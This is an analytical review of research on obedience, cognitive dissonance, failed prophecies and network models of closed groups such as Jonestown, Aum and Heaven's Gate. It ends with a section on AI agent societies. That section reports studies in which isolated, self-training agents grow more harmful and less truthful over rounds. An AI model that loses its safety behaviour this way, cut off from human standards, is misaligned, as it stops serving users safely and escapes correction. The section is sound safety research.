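### Milgram's shock experiments

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s had many more steps. He told volunteers they were helping to study how punishment affects memory. Each volunteer acted as "teacher" and had to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every mistake, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used a fixed series of four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

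In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. He then varied the situation and reported most of the results in *Obedience to Authority* (1974).

| Variant | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | About 20% |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
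| Someone else presses the switches while the participant does another task | 92.5% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 2.5% |

Milgram never tested whether raising the shock in small steps made participants more obedient. None of his variants began with an order to give a severe shock, so it is unknown how much of the obedience was due to the steps. The steps look like a model of norm escalation, because someone who refuses to give 300 volts has to explain why 285 was acceptable. But the last row shows that they were not enough by themselves. When participants could choose the level on the same 30 switches, only one in 40 reached the top.

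Milgram's most relevant result for closed groups is that obedience fell to 10 percent when two fellow teachers refused to continue, one at 150 volts and the other at 210. This suggests that open refusal can lead others to stop obeying a leader, and that a group loses this protection when it drives out objectors. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, makes the result less certain. Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, because 79 percent of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the end. In the basic version, 70 percent of 40 people were ready to continue beyond 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's equivalent. Another 30 people first watched an actor refuse at 90 volts, and 63 percent of them were still ready to continue. The difference from the basic version was too small to rule out chance.

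Milgram used two refusers, who quit after hearing the learner protest. Burger used only one, who quit before the learner had asked to leave. Someone who objects alone and that early may seem merely squeamish. Christine Miller was also alone when she argued with Jones on the last day at Jonestown, but the experiments don't show whether a second speaker would have changed the outcome.

Some of Milgram's participants may also have doubted that the learner was really in pain. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues analysed an unpublished comparison from his files and found that people who believed the pain was real were more likely to stop. The 65 percent obedience rate therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger.

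### Obedience or shared purpose

Milgram thought that his participants had stopped feeling responsible and saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter. Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith argue instead, in *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012), that people continued when they identified with the experimenter and the scientific community he represented, and stopped when they identified with the learner. On this view, which they call "engaged followership", participants cooperated because they thought the work was worthwhile.

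The variants fit this idea reasonably well, since moving the experimenter out of the room or the learner into it changes which of them the participant feels closer to. The prompts fit it too, since nobody in Burger's replication continued after the fourth prompt, the only one that amounted to a direct order. But these people had already resisted three prompts, so they may have been about to stop anyway.

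Participants' own explanations are harder to interpret. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied recordings of interviews that Milgram's staff held straight after the sessions. Many participants said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, and relatively few said they had been committed to his goals. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, replied that these findings confirm and extend their account. Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, answered that several processes had led people to comply. Hollander and Turowetz have the stronger argument, because if trust, politeness and belief in science all count as identification with the experimenter, it is hard to imagine an answer that would contradict Haslam and Reicher's theory.

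In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues also found that participants' later comments were most striking for how pleased they were to have taken part. But by then Milgram had told them that the learner was unharmed and that they had helped science, which would have pleased them whatever their reasons for pressing the switches.

Both kinds of compliance appear in the case histories. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the Aum doctor who felt elated when Asahara chose him for a murder, resembles an engaged follower. Edith Roller, who doubted the argument for dying but joined the line at the Jonestown rehearsal, fits that description less well. A leader can evidently get the same act from people who have different reasons for it, so public agreement is weak evidence of how many members share the leader's purpose.

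### Suffering to join a group

Many explanations of growing commitment rely on cognitive dissonance, a theory that the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957. It holds that people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs conflict, or when a belief conflicts with an action, and that they try to relieve it by changing one of the two. A past action can't be undone, so the belief is often easier to change. Someone who has given a house to a church and begins to doubt its leader can either admit a terrible mistake or decide that the leader deserves trust after all.

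Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested this reasoning in 1959 with 63 college women who had volunteered for a discussion group about sex. They randomly assigned the women to three conditions. Women in the "severe" condition had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, those in the "mild" condition read a few tamer words aloud, and the rest read nothing. All of them then heard a recording of a deliberately tedious conversation about the sexual behaviour of animals, which they believed was a live meeting of the group. Women in the severe condition gave the discussion an average total of about 98 points, compared with 82 in the mild condition and 80 among those who had read nothing.

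Because the women were assigned to initiations at random, greater eagerness to join can't explain the difference. Critics argued that the obscene passages might have aroused the women or made them curious about later meetings. In 1966 Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson answered part of this objection by using electric shocks as the initiation. People who received strong shocks to join also rated a dull group more highly than those who received weak ones. Equally strong shocks unrelated to joining did not have this effect.

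The women rated one conversation a few minutes after their embarrassment. Neither experiment measured loyalty, since nobody followed up to see whether the women came back for a second meeting or would have given anything up for the group.

### Spending more on a failing plan

In 1976, Barry Staw tested whether people also invest more in a decision because it has gone badly. He had 240 business students play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others were told that an earlier executive had chosen. All then read that the chosen division had either improved or declined over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The results below show the average amount they gave to the division that had received the first grant.

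| Who made the first choice | Division declined | Division improved |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| An earlier executive | $9.4 million | $8.3 million |

In Staw's experiment, people put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Staw attributed this to self-justification, which is closely related to dissonance, because investing again lets people keep believing that their first investment was sensible. This "escalation of commitment" can also have ordinary causes, since a struggling division may need more money and a manager who changes course may look weak. In a 2012 meta-analysis of decades of research, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that responsibility for the original decision increased commitment on average. Sunk costs (money already spent) and features of the project also affected commitment, so self-justification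 is only part of the explanation.

The table suggests a simple remedy of letting someone else make the second decision. In Aum, the leaders who had hidden a follower's accidental death also decided what to do about the witness. But those leaders risked prison, whereas Staw's students risked only imaginary money, so self-interest can explain much of what the leaders did even if they felt no need to justify themselves.

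### The large test of dissonance

The most common laboratory method for studying dissonance is "induced compliance", in which people argue for something they oppose. The theory predicts that people who feel they chose to do this will shift their opinion toward the position they argued, because they have no outside excuse for arguing it. If the experimenter told them to do it, they can blame the instruction and keep their opinion.

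*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The design followed a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which reported a very large effect but had only ten people in each group. Most students wrote either a neutral essay or arguments for raising tuition fees, which nearly all of them opposed. Experimenters reminded some of those arguing for higher fees that they were free to decline, and instructed the others to write the arguments.

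| Task | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Later support for the policy (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for the policy, with a reminder of choice | 6.50 | 2.60 |
| Argue for the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| Write a neutral essay, with a reminder of choice | 6.91 | 2.14 |

Arguing for the policy left students about half a point more favourable to it than writing on a neutral subject did, though they still strongly opposed it. They also reported more discomfort. Having a free choice made no detectable difference to their opinions. Dissonance theory holds that discomfort drives the change in opinion, but among students given a free choice, those who felt most uncomfortable supported the policy less. Students may simply have persuaded themselves a little by thinking of arguments.

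Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend dissonance theory in a *Psychology Today* column, *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They note that students in the "instructed" condition still felt moderately free, so they too should have experienced dissonance. Two reanalyses also found that students who felt freer changed their opinions more. This is a reasonable objection to treating the experiment as a refutation. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues agree that testing one method can't disprove the whole theory. But they found nine earlier studies that reported support for dissonance even though the low-choice group had felt freer than the instructed students did. They add that the reanalyses show only a correlation, since people with strong views might both feel less free and be less likely to change them.

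The older evidence is also weaker than its volume suggests. Of about 100 earlier experiments that Sleegers and colleagues list, all but four averaged fewer than 35 people per condition. Researchers also often dropped participants who refused to write the essay or argued against the assigned position, sometimes a fifth of a group. Vaidis and colleagues explain that these people have the strongest opinions, so removing them leaves a group more likely to change. This selective exit can make an experiment appear to change minds more than it did.

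On the classic theory, compulsory declarations of loyalty, such as the written pledges at Jonestown and similar rituals elsewhere, should change few minds because people can tell themselves they were forced to make them. But if instructed and voluntary arguments have the same effect, as in the new result, compulsory declarations could also shift members' opinions. The shift in the experiment was small, though, and came from one essay. Nobody knows whether the effects of a hundred such essays would add up or whether the writers would learn to produce them without thinking.

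### "When Prophecy Fails"

The best-known application of dissonance to religion came before Festinger's book on the theory. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue believers in flying saucers. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group under false pretences, along with several paid observers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that the group had made little effort to win converts before the date. When the saucers and the flood did not arrive, Martin received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world, and members who had avoided reporters began calling them. The psychologists concluded that believers whose prophecy fails may become more fervent and seek converts for reassurance, provided they have made serious sacrifices and have fellow believers around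 them.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compares this account with Festinger's papers, part of which an archive in Michigan had only recently unsealed. The papers contradict the claim that the group was quiet before December. Martin and her closest followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, had shared her messages with flying-saucer enthusiasts, published the prophecy in a magazine and talked to local teenagers so persistently that parents complained. *When Prophecy Fails* also treats similar events differently depending on the date. When Martin spent over an hour in early December explaining her beliefs to a man selling cemetery plots, the book did not count it as a recruitment drive, but it gives the hour and a half she spent with an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of one.

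The researchers had also helped to produce what they reported. Members believed that Riecken, whom they called "Brother Henry", had a special spiritual rank, and he encouraged this belief. When the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he had doubts and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything and broken with the outside world, and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken returned and said his faith was restored. Martin wrote the message about the saved world only after this. Another observer had invented a dream about a rescue from a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation of her prophecy. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the membership.

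Laughead's speech still vividly describes how people who have sacrificed a lot for a belief can feel unable to doubt it. But he gave it to someone who had just begged for reassurance, so it isn't evidence of what he would have said unprompted.

The group broke up within weeks. In 1955 Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she had never really expected aliens to pick her up in person, and Kelly found no mention of the flood or the later message in 24 volumes of Martin's teachings. Kelly calls this recanting and concludes that every major claim in the book is false. That goes slightly too far, because members did accept the new message for at least a few days, and denying that one ever expected a rescue is itself a way to explain away a failure. Martin and the Laugheads also kept their wider belief in messages from aliens, which the historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should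 have given more weight. However, Festinger and his colleagues had claimed to explain religions that lasted for centuries, and a few days of faith in a rewritten prophecy is weak evidence for that claim.

### What failed prophecies do to belief

Later field studies mostly found the opposite of what the book predicted. Kelly cites a 1962 study of Pentecostals who showed no new urge to convert others after a predicted disaster did not come. Robert Balch, the sociologist who had infiltrated Heaven's Gate, found that a failed prediction reduced the size, conviction and enthusiasm of a Baha'i splinter group. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions of specific dates harmed recruitment.

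Scholars of religion had come to accept that groups usually survive failed prophecies. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that this belief rests on survivorship bias, because researchers rarely study groups that collapse soon after a prophecy fails. Even among published cases, the most common outcome was the end of the group. Groups that based their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations.

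The title of that article is too strong as a general rule. Peoples Temple kept growing after the nuclear war Jones predicted for 1967 did not happen, and Heaven's Gate lasted two decades after the first spacecraft it expected did not arrive. But Heaven's Gate lost most of its members during that time, and when doubters leave in this way, a failed prophecy can seem to strengthen belief even if each remaining member is slightly less certain than before.

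Some experimental evidence supports a narrower claim, that some committed believers respond to bad news by defending their faith harder, at least for a while. The Harmon-Joneses cite a 1975 study by Daniel Batson, in which young Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God. Those who believed the article was genuine expressed stronger faith afterwards. However, Batson could not randomly assign who believed the article, and stronger faith reported on a questionnaire minutes later may not last. The evidence does not show that groups normally respond this way, or that failure reliably produces new zeal.

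### From strangers to friends

Milgram's participants met the experimenter once and went home within about an hour. Members of Peoples Temple had known Jones for years and lived with the people watching them. Time and friendship could strengthen or weaken the effects found in the laboratory, and a few studies offer some evidence about which is more likely.

Milgram ran but never published a version with 20 pairs of friends, relatives or neighbours. One of each pair became the learner and secretly agreed to act out the pain. Only three of the 20 teachers, or 15 percent, went to 450 volts. Personal ties can therefore greatly reduce obedience, and the rules against close friendship in Heaven's Gate may have weakened this effect. But on the day of the Jonestown deaths, a Temple member in Georgetown killed her two younger children after orders came by radio. Milgram's variants suggest that both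 her relationship to the victims and her distance from the leader should have made obedience unlikely. His hour-long sessions could not reproduce the changes that years of commitment had evidently made in her.

Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas also tested the initiation effect in a real group, following six sets of recruits through the months-long hazing of an American fraternity. They reported in 2022 that harsher treatment did little to increase solidarity. A study of one fraternity isn't conclusive, and the recruits probably arrived already eager to belong. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that suffering alone bound people to Jones or Asahara. Harsh practices may have more effect by driving out the unwilling, or by giving leaders secrets to hold over members.

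Staw's finding has held up better. With Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput, he followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that banks were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers had left. New managers have a selfish reason to do this, since the losses count against their predecessors, but it is still useful. Peoples Temple, Aum and Heaven's Gate had no procedure for replacing a leader whose decisions had failed.

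## Mathematical models of exit, leaders and enforced norms

Most laboratory experiments record what one person does in an hour. A mathematical model can follow a whole group for any length of time, but the modeller has to assume how each member behaves. Four models are relevant to closed groups. The first assumes that doubters leave, the second that members police one another to hide their own doubts, the third that a leader keeps followers apart, and the fourth that beliefs reinforce one another. Each includes a quantity that could represent isolation, but the meaning and effects of isolation differ between the models.

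### Selective exit, step by step

Take ten members with commitment levels from 1 to 10, and suppose that anyone more than 2 points below the current average leaves.

| Members present | Average | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 4 to 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 to 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 8 | Nobody |

Half the group has left, and the average has risen by 2.5 points although nobody has changed their mind. Member 5 started close to the average and left only because others had left first.

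The process also stops by itself once the lowest remaining level is at least 10 − 2d, where d is the number of points below the average that members will tolerate being. A tolerance of 1 leaves only members at levels 8 to 10, with an average of 9, while a tolerance of 3 leaves those at levels 4 to 10, with an average of 7. No one in either case becomes more committed than the most committed member was at the start.

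If members can't leave, the average stays at 5.5. If they also influence one another equally, they all drift towards 5.5, and the most committed become more moderate. A group that members can't leave therefore needs some other mechanism to escalate.

The effect of exit also depends on who leaves. If members 8, 9 and 10 leave, the average falls to 4. The departure of the eight young radicals from Peoples Temple in 1973 may have lowered the group's average in the same way.

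The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, named the mechanism after a method of cooling trapped atoms, in which the fastest atoms escape and leave the rest colder on average. In groups, the "cooler" members escape. Yudkowsky could not recall seeing the analogy elsewhere but said someone might have noted it before. A commenter in *evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example*, a discussion on the same website, credits Russell Hardin with proposing the mechanism earlier, in a book on rational choice.

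Yudkowsky wanted to explain why cults become more fanatical after a failed prophecy, which happens less often than he assumed. His best example comes from a mailing list he belonged to and involves no prophecy. A few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them left, and the list moved to the left. He also suggested that undecided people who stay hear arguments from only one side. If the five remaining members in the numerical example all moved to their new average, member 6 would rise to 8. That would be a real change of mind, and it could not have happened without the departures.

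Membership records give the idea mixed support. Heaven's Gate fits it best, since its leaders let doubters go and most members left. But some of those who died in 1997 had left and later come back, so leaving was not a reliable sign of weak commitment. Peoples Temple fits less well, because it rehearsed and carried out mass death at Jonestown, where leaving was hardest. Member counts don't show whether the leavers were less committed than those who stayed. Testing that would require a measure of commitment taken before the leavers left, such as attendance or donations.

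Closing the exits can even speed up escalation if members convert one another. Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, review a model by Carlos Castillo-Chavez in which contact turns susceptible people into recent converts and then into full fanatics, while some people at each stage return to ordinary life. The number of fanatics grows when

β × E/C > γ + m

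where β is the rate at which fanatics win over recent converts, E/C is the recent converts' share of everyone open to the ideology, γ is the rate at which fanatics give it up, and m is the death rate. Take invented yearly values of β = 0.5, E/C = 0.4 and m = 0.01. If γ is 0.25, the left side is 0.20 and the right side 0.26, so the number of fanatics shrinks by about 6 percent a year. If nobody can leave, γ is zero and their number grows by about 19 percent a year, at least until the supply of recent converts runs down.

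### People who enforce a rule they reject

In a sealed group, members may also pressure one another to support a rule that most of them dislike. Why they would punish others for breaking such a rule is harder to explain than why they would obey it. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, suggest that people criticise rule-breakers to look sincere, because someone who merely obeys might be pretending.

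In their model, a few true believers support a norm and everyone else privately rejects it. Each person sees only their neighbours. Let P be the share of neighbours who are pressing for obedience minus the share pressing for defiance. A person who rejects the norm follows these rules:

- Obey if P > S, where S is the strength of the person's private conviction.
- Also enforce the norm if P > S + K, where K is the extra cost of enforcing it.

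Centola and his co-authors set K at 0.125 and gave each disbeliever a value of S between 0 and 0.38. Someone with S = 0.2 and eight neighbours will obey if two of them enforce the norm and none resists, because P is then 2/8, or 0.25, which exceeds S. If three enforce it, P rises to 0.375. This exceeds S + K, which is 0.325, so the person starts enforcing the norm too and adds to the pressure on their neighbours.

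People who act on their real beliefs follow a different rule and enforce if S × W > K, where W is the share of neighbours whose behaviour they dislike. True believers, whose S is 1, therefore stop enforcing once nearly everyone around them obeys, and by then the disbelievers are keeping the norm going.

In a population of 1,000 where people could see only their neighbours, five believers scattered at random did not start a cascade, but a small cluster could make almost everyone obey and enforce the norm. When everyone could see everyone else, a cascade needed about a third of the population to believe. Cascades also did not occur once more than about a tenth of ties were random links between distant neighbourhoods, because neighbours then shared too few contacts to put pressure on the same person. Adding an equal number of equally stubborn opponents did not stop the cascades.

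Sincere belief could also make the norm collapse. Centola and colleagues modeled people who gradually came to believe in the norm after enforcing it for a long time. These converts no longer had doubts to hide, and their new belief was too weak to make them enforce the norm for its own sake. As they stopped enforcing it, the pressure on everyone else fell, until two-thirds of the population refused to obey. In this model, the most dangerous stage is when many members still have doubts they are anxious to hide.

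The model assumes that people know only what their neighbours do, so small circles can mislead them about how much support a norm has. But a study of vegetarian housing cooperatives by James Kitts, which the paper cites, found that close ties made members better at judging support for the food rules, because members admitted to friends that they had broken the rules. Small circles may therefore hide dissent only where members can't trust one another, as in groups that reward informing or discourage friendship.

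Jonestown's mass meetings look more like the version of the model in which everyone sees everyone. In that version, a handful of believers can't start a cascade, but once everyone is enforcing the norm, nobody gains by being the first to stop. A norm could therefore take hold in a small circle, such as the Temple's Planning Commission, then survive in a large assembly once leaders imposed it there. This is conjecture, and the model leaves out the leaders' control over food, housing and punishment.

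The model also doesn't explain why a rule becomes more extreme, only how members can sustain a fixed one. The wish to look sincere might explain the escalation. When members are required to enforce a rule, enforcing it is little proof of sincerity, so a member who wants to stand out has to offer more than the leaders asked for. That would fit the Aum disciples who suggested people to kill, though they may have just wanted promotion.

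### The wine-tasting experiment

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested whether people really behave like this. They begin with the last meeting at Jonestown and ask whether some of those who attacked Christine Miller were hiding doubts, though they accept that nobody can now find out.

In their first study, 52 students each tasted three samples of non-alcoholic wine. Samples A and B came from the same bottle, and C contained added vinegar. Before rating the wines, each student saw the ratings of four other tasters, all simulated by a computer. All four praised A and rated B even lower than the vinegary wine. After the student had rated the wines, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the other four and gave A and B the same rating.

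A computer crash destroyed one student's data. Of the other 51 students, 27 rated B below the identical A, 13 rated them equally, and 11 preferred B. The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. A random half believed that everyone would see their grades, and the rest believed the grades were anonymous.

| Student's own wine ratings | Higher grade in public | Higher grade in private |
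|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the majority about B | The majority | The dissenter |
| Did not agree | The dissenter | The dissenter |

The students who had gone along with the majority thus favoured the dissenter in private but marked him down in public. The association between conforming and favouring the majority depended on whether judgements were public, and this effect was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.03). A second study found the same behaviour when participants judged an academic text. A third found that observers took people who enforced a norm to be sincere supporters of it. The deception therefore works, which gives insecure members a reason to use it. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan note in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that, on this argument, enforcement will continue as long as a group has insecure members.

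The first study is good evidence that false enforcement exists, but it can't show how common it is. Willer and colleagues did not ask students what they privately believed, because the question might have influenced them, so some of the 27 may have honestly preferred A. Since the wines were identical, about as many students should prefer A as B by chance, and 11 preferred B even against the majority. The critical comparison also has only about 13 or 14 students in each half. Students may have wanted to look consistent rather than sincere, and giving a stranger a poor grade for wine tasting is much easier than publicly condemning a friend.

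### A leader at the centre of a star

A group can also keep members from discovering one another's doubts by stopping them from talking to each other. Yu, Grazioli and colleagues (2019), in *Local Graph Stability in Exponential Family Random Graph Models*, study a model of a star-shaped group, in which the leader is tied to every follower and no two followers are tied to each other. They name Peoples Temple and Heaven's Gate as groups with some of these features. Butts and Murray-Watters (2026), in *A Behavioral Micro-foundation for Cross-sectional Network Models*, interpret the same model as the result of members' choices.

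The model has two terms:

- Interaction cost, x, is the value of one additional tie. It is negative when contact is risky or tiring.
- Distrust of strangers, y, is the value of each pair of people who have neither a tie nor a contact in common. It is negative when members dislike being in a group with someone nobody can vouch for.

A network's probability is proportional to exp(x × number of ties + y × number of stranger pairs). A star network has no stranger pairs because the leader connects everyone.

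To see when the star is stable, consider changing one tie. If two followers become friends, the exponent changes by x, so the star is more probable than the new network only if x is below zero. If a follower breaks with the leader, the group saves the cost of one tie, but the follower becomes a stranger to all v − 1 other people, where v is the size of the group. The star is the more probable network only if x is greater than (v − 1)y. Both conditions hold when

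(v − 1)y < x < 0

For seven people and y = −1, x must therefore lie between −6 and 0. A leader who wants to keep the star has to make contact costly, but not so costly that followers give up their tie to the leader as well. Yu and colleagues' formulas give the chance that one randomly proposed change breaks the star:

| Interaction cost x (seven people, y = −1) | Two followers form a tie | A follower loses the tie to the leader |
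|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.3% | 0.2% |
| −3 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| −5 | 0.5% | 10.5% |

More distrust reduces the second risk. When x is −5 and y is −2, the chance that a follower breaks with the leader falls to about 0.03 percent. In the model, a leader therefore has a reason to spread suspicion as well as to discourage friendship.

The star can collapse suddenly because the same interaction cost applies to every pair. Six followers have 15 possible friendships, which are all unattractive while x is slightly below zero and all become attractive once it rises above zero. Butts and Murray-Watters ran 100,000 simulations with different values of x and y and found a fairly sharp boundary between highly centralised groups and the rest. If contact becomes easy, followers form a dense network without a centre. If distrust disappears while contact stays difficult, ties vanish and the group falls apart.

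The rules for forming ties matter too. If either person can start a relationship at first, but later both must agree, the change has the same effect as lowering x by about 2.2. A group with x at 1 would move to about −1.2, where the star is stable, although nobody's preferences have changed. A group already close to the lower limit could dissolve instead.

Real groups would probably change less abruptly, because people differ in how much they want friends. Butts and Murray-Watters found this in a model of friendships among 71 members of a New England law firm. When they removed the below-average preferences for friendship from the model, the network became extremely dense, so the less sociable lawyers had been keeping it sparse.

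The star also fits the historical groups imperfectly. Most residents of Jonestown had relatives there, and Heaven's Gate assigned each member a partner. Aum fits better because friendships among its renunciates were weak. In a pure star, followers can't police each other, so the leader has to apply all the pressure in person. The members who shouted Miller down at Jonestown behaved more like the enforcers in Centola's model.

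### Beliefs that support one another

*Collective Dynamics of Belief Evolution under Cognitive Coherence and Social Conformity* (Rodriguez, Bollen and Ahn, 2015) models each person as holding a set of linked beliefs, and some sets fit together better than others. A follower might believe that the guru is good, that the guru approves of killing and that killing is wrong. These three beliefs conflict, and changing any one removes the conflict. Aum's doctrine of *poa* changed the belief that killing is wrong.

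People in the model exchange beliefs with their contacts. They accept a new belief if it makes their own beliefs more coherent or closer to those of their contacts, and occasionally accept one that does neither. One parameter sets how much they care about coherence, and another sets how much they care about agreeing with their contacts.

Rodriguez and colleagues then modeled a small group with coherent beliefs alongside a large majority. The parameter μ is the share of the small group's ties that lead to outsiders. When μ was low, the small group kept its beliefs whatever the majority thought. When μ was high enough, a majority with coherent beliefs converted the small group. The small group could hold out despite extensive contact if the majority's beliefs were not coherent, or if the small group's members cared enough about coherence.

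The last result matches Heaven's Gate, whose web designers dealt with clients and read material online without changing their minds. But clients rarely discuss religion with their web designers, so counting business contacts would overstate μ. The model also assumes that contact pulls people towards agreement, but being kidnapped by deprogrammers made some Unification Church members more fanatical.

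### Four kinds of isolation

| Model | What stands for isolation | Effect of more isolation | Evidence that could set its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective exit | How far below the average members can fall before they leave (d) | Fewer people leave, and the average rises less | Dates of departure, with earlier attendance, donations or complaints |
| Enforced norms | Lack of ties beyond a member's own circle | A small cluster of believers can start a cascade more easily | Housing and work lists; anonymous surveys of members' views and their guesses about others' |
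| Star network | Cost of contact between members (x) | The star becomes more stable, then breaks if the cost is too high | Records of who talked to whom, and of punishments for private friendships |
| Linked beliefs | Lack of ties to outsiders (low μ) | The group becomes harder to convert | Letters, calls, visits and outside jobs |

One event can change these quantities in different directions. The move to Guyana cut Temple members' ties to outsiders and made leaving harder, but it brought members together in one settlement, where they saw one another every day. The models predict that the move protected the group's beliefs and stopped selective exit, but may have weakened any star network around Jones. Researchers can't test the claim that isolation made Jonestown deadly until they specify who was isolated from whom.

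None of the four papers that developed or interpreted the last three models estimates model parameters from the records of a high-demand group. The only real data in the two papers on the star network come from the same law firm. All these models also measure time in rounds of interaction rather than days, so they can show which changes come first but not how many months a group would need to make them. Records from Jonestown could provide a partial test. Tupper's summaries identify residents who avoided saying what they would do in a final White Night. If work and housing lists survive, a researcher could check whether these people lived or worked together, then search diaries and interviews for signs that they knew of one another's doubts.

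## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Groups of AI agents can leave fuller records than Jonestown did, because researchers can store every message and question each agent privately. It is harder to tell whether an agent that falls silent in a simulated commune under threat is responding to the other agents or repeating a story it learned in training.

Even without stories about cults, the cause of similar behaviour can be unclear. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) point out in *Behavior is Not Enough* that agents may behave alike because they share expectations, pursue the same reward or simply copy one another. Resemblance to human behaviour is therefore weak evidence that agents and humans share a mechanism. Removing the supposed cause to see whether the behaviour disappears is more informative.

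### The argument that isolation erodes safety

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents can't keep learning from itself, be completely isolated and stay safe all at once. They represent human standards as a probability distribution, π*, over everything an agent might write, in which acceptable texts are likely and harmful ones unlikely. The agents become less safe as their own distribution moves away from π*.

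In each round the agents write texts and then train on them. They count as isolated if human standards affect their next state, Θₜ₊₁, only through their current state, Θₜ. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then says that

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the agents' state reveals about human standards. Processing can't add information about something the process has no contact with, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't restore a line missing from the first copy.

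The sign ≤ includes equality, so the theorem allows agents to keep everything they started with. To get from "cannot grow" to "decays", Wang and colleagues add an assumption that they call "locality of maintenance". Suppose that some kind of safe behaviour, A, has probability Pₜ(A), and that neither A nor anything similar appears in one round's training texts. They assume that its expected probability after training is at most

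(1 − η) × Pₜ(A) + r

where η is a fraction between 0 and 1 and r is an error term. If η is 0.1 and r is zero, the behaviour loses at least a tenth of its probability, on average, in each round from which it is missing.

Rare behaviour is often missing from a round of texts. If one text in 1,000 shows it and the agents write 1,000 texts per round (both figures are invented), the chance that a round contains no example is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. An agent could lose the habit of refusing a very unusual request because such requests seldom come up.

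The argument describes a plausible way for safety to decay, but it doesn't prove that decay is unavoidable. It starts after some safe behaviour has already become rare, and its assumption covers only the rounds in which that behaviour is missing. Training in the other rounds could make the behaviour more likely again. Isolated agents could also keep an unchanged copy of their original rules and train on it every round, much as Benedictine newcomers hear the whole Rule three times in their first year. The paper's formal conclusion is that isolated self-training "typically" degrades safety, which is weaker than the impossibility claimed in its abstract.

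### Twenty rounds without a control group

Wang and colleagues tested their argument on agents running Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one setup, a questioner and a solver improved each other through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it receives. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory. Over 20 rounds, they measured the agents' responses to 50 harmful requests and 817 questions that test for common falsehoods.

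In the reinforcement-learning version, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and truthfulness fell. In the memory version, harmfulness rose more slowly but truthfulness fell faster. The harmfulness score was high from the start because the researchers were trying to overcome the model's refusals. It therefore measures how easily an outsider could obtain harmful answers, not whether the agents had adopted harmful aims.

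No group with outside contact went through the same 20 rounds, so the experiment can't show whether isolation caused the decline or whether almost any further training would have.

A study with a better comparison suggests that this matters. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a model on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. At the strongest training setting, the model's score on the same truthfulness test fell from 0.366 to 0.187. But training on an equal number of posts from Reddit, where people write most of the content, lowered the score to 0.214. At the weakest setting, the Reddit posts lowered it slightly more than the agents' posts did. Without the Reddit comparison, readers could easily have blamed the whole loss on agents talking to agents.

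Wang and colleagues propose several remedies, including using an outside checker, regularly restoring an earlier version of the model and adding fresh outside data, but they report no trials of them. Running the same agents with and without fresh data would test both the remedy and the original claim about isolation.

### Crustafarianism

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days it had a religion, Crustafarianism, based on the image of a lobster shedding its shell. An account called RenBot issued five tenets, three rituals and 32 verses, according to New Humanist. The doctrine addressed the fact that language models can consider only a certain amount of text at once and lose the rest. "Molting" meant discarding stale information while keeping essential memories.

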